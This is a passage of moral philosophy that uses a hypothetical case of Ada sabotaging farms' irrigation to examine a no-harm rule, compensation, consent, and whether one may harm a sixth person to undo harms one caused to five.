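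Ada might take 20 from the north farmer's gain and pay it to the west farmer. Nobody would then be worse off, so the plan would pass as long as she really would pay. This is fairly similar to buying a painting to destroy it, except that the painting's owner agreed to sell. If the west farmer refuses the money, he may still complain about being forced into the bargain, but no longer about his overall loss.

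The hardest case arises when Ada could reduce the number of people she harms. Suppose she has set timers on five farms and now regrets it. She can stop them only by bursting the main pipe, which will flood a sixth farm and ruin its crop. If the rule's purpose were to minimise the number of people Ada harms, she should burst the pipe. But the act test forbids this, because the sixth farmer's crop is safe if she does nothing more.

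If a stranger had set the five timers, a no-harm rule would not let Ada flood the sixth farm to save the other five. Some people will think that protecting the sixth farmer here too puts too much weight on him, but it would be strange if he lost that protection because Ada set the timers herself. She may ask for his permission and offer to pay for his crop. If he refuses, she has to leave the pipe alone and answer for the five crops she has destroyed.
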